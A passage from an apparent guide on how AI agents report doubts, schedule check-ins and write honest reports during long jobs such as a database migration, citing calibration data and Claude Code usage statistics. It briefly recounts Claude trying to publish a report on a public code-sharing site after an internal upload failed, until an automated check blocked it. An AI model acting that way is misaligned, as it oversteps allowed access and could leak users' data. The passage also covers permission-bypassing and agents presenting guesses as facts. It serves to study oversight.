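On Friday, the user can also withhold permission for whole classes of action, such as deleting tables. This protects the user even if the assistant doesn't recognise the danger on Sunday.

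The report before an irreversible step should say what the step is, what would be lost, what the assistant has found so far, and what will happen if nobody replies:

> I've stopped before switching the website to the new database, because I can't undo the switch without losing any new orders. The 41,000 active accounts are in the new database. 212 phone numbers failed to convert, but everything else I tested matched. The copy took 11 hours, and I had expected seven at most. I haven't found out why. If you approve, I'll switch at six on Monday morning. If I don't hear from you, the website will stay on the old database and staff can work as usual.

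The message compares progress with the plan and gives no confidence figure. In the household tasks, the number of steps already taken predicted failure fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both Qwen and Llama. The agents' own forecasts of success scored 0.53 for Qwen and 0.29 for Llama, where guessing would score 0.5. Over the last ten steps, the forecasts were too high by 42 percentage points for Qwen and 83 for Llama. These are small models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was also overconfident at every step of a shorter question-answering task.

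Researchers have done little work on the decisions that matter most here. Lin and colleagues sorted 120 papers by the stage of an agent's work and by method. The table shows two of the methods, and a paper can be counted more than once.

| Stage | Combining doubts across steps | Stopping, asking or handing over |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving information | 14 | 11 |
| Memory | 6 | 5 |
| Reasoning over several steps | 15 | 3 |
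| Using tools | 4 | 2 |
| Working with other agents | 8 | 2 |
| Planning | 7 | 1 |

An assistant decides whether to accept a job during planning, and it deletes tables during tool use. Together, those two stages have three entries for stopping, asking or handing over, compared with eleven for retrieval. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that other fields may have covered this gap under different names. Even so, a designer will find few ready-made methods.

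### Frequent or few check-ins

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can choose how closely to supervise it. In Anthropic's data on autonomy from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

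That reading is plausible, but the kind of watching it describes suits short jobs, and nobody can keep it up for a migration that runs all weekend. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table lists the most common reasons for stops of all kinds, as classified by Claude.

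| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
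| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Choices of approach, vague requests and missing access account for 60% of Claude's stops. Some of these uncertainties emerge only during the work, but an assistant that looks for them before starting can avoid many stops that would stall the job until the user returns. Anthropic notes that the figures don't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

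Frequent check-ins have one clear advantage over reporting only when confidence is low, because they don't depend on the assistant detecting its own mistakes. In the household tasks, the agents' average confidence in the action that turned out to be their first error was above 84%, so an assistant that reports only when its confidence is low would usually not have reported at that point.

But a check-in works only if the user catches the error. The 1,053 testers in the study blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and their attention declined over a session. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Repeated requests also lead people to switch them off, which removes the important requests along with the trivial ones. About 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions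 began with the requests bypassed.

False alarms accumulate as errors do. If an assistant tests itself after each of 50 steps and each test has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 64% of error-free jobs will produce at least one.

The automated check isn't enough on its own. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Even Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the migration is one of those.

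Few check-ins seem better than many for the migration, provided that they are scheduled in the plan rather than triggered by the assistant's confidence. One should come after Friday's trial copy, when a misreading of the database is still easy to correct, and another before the website switches over. Automatic tests can cover the steps between them. Spacing out check-ins won't by itself make users attentive, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Each check-in should therefore give the user something to judge, such as a plan, since Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than commands. More frequent check-ins make sense when the user is present anyway and the assistant is doing an unfamiliar job with no backup.

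### After the work

On Monday the user needs to know what to do next, and the assistant's doubts matter mainly for that. A report might read:

> The website has been using the new database since six this morning, as you approved on Sunday. It holds all 41,000 active accounts. The most urgent problem is that 212 phone numbers failed to convert, and I left them blank. Drivers will need 30 of them today, and the list is attached. I left out 300 entries that I assumed were tests from how they looked. They're still in the old database. I compared every name, address and phone number, but I didn't open the attachments, and I couldn't run the monthly sales report because I don't have access to it. The first copy stopped on Saturday at account 30,000, so I deleted the partial copy and started again. The log shows both attempts. On Friday I said I had no record with databases this large. I now have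 one success, apart from the phone numbers.

The assistant reports the failed copy even though it recovered, because a workaround can be riskier than the original failure. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded and Claude had said only "I've shared the report", the user wouldn't have known about the leak.

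OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires an assistant that can't carry out an instruction to say so explicitly and then attempt the rest. The assistant should also report any checks it didn't do. For example, if it tested a new database without opening the attachments, reporting only "I tested the new database" suggests that the attachments are fine. It should add "I didn't open the attachments" so that the user knows to check them.

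An assistant can write such a report only if it has kept track of its doubts. During long jobs, agents save notes for themselves, and Lin and colleagues warn that an agent may store a guess and later present it as a fact. On Saturday the assistant might write "300 test entries, leave out", and on Monday nothing in the note would show that this was a guess. Lin and colleagues found few methods designed for this problem. As a simple precaution, the assistant can label each note when it writes it as something the user said, something a test showed, or something it assumed. It can then copy the assumptions into Monday's report.
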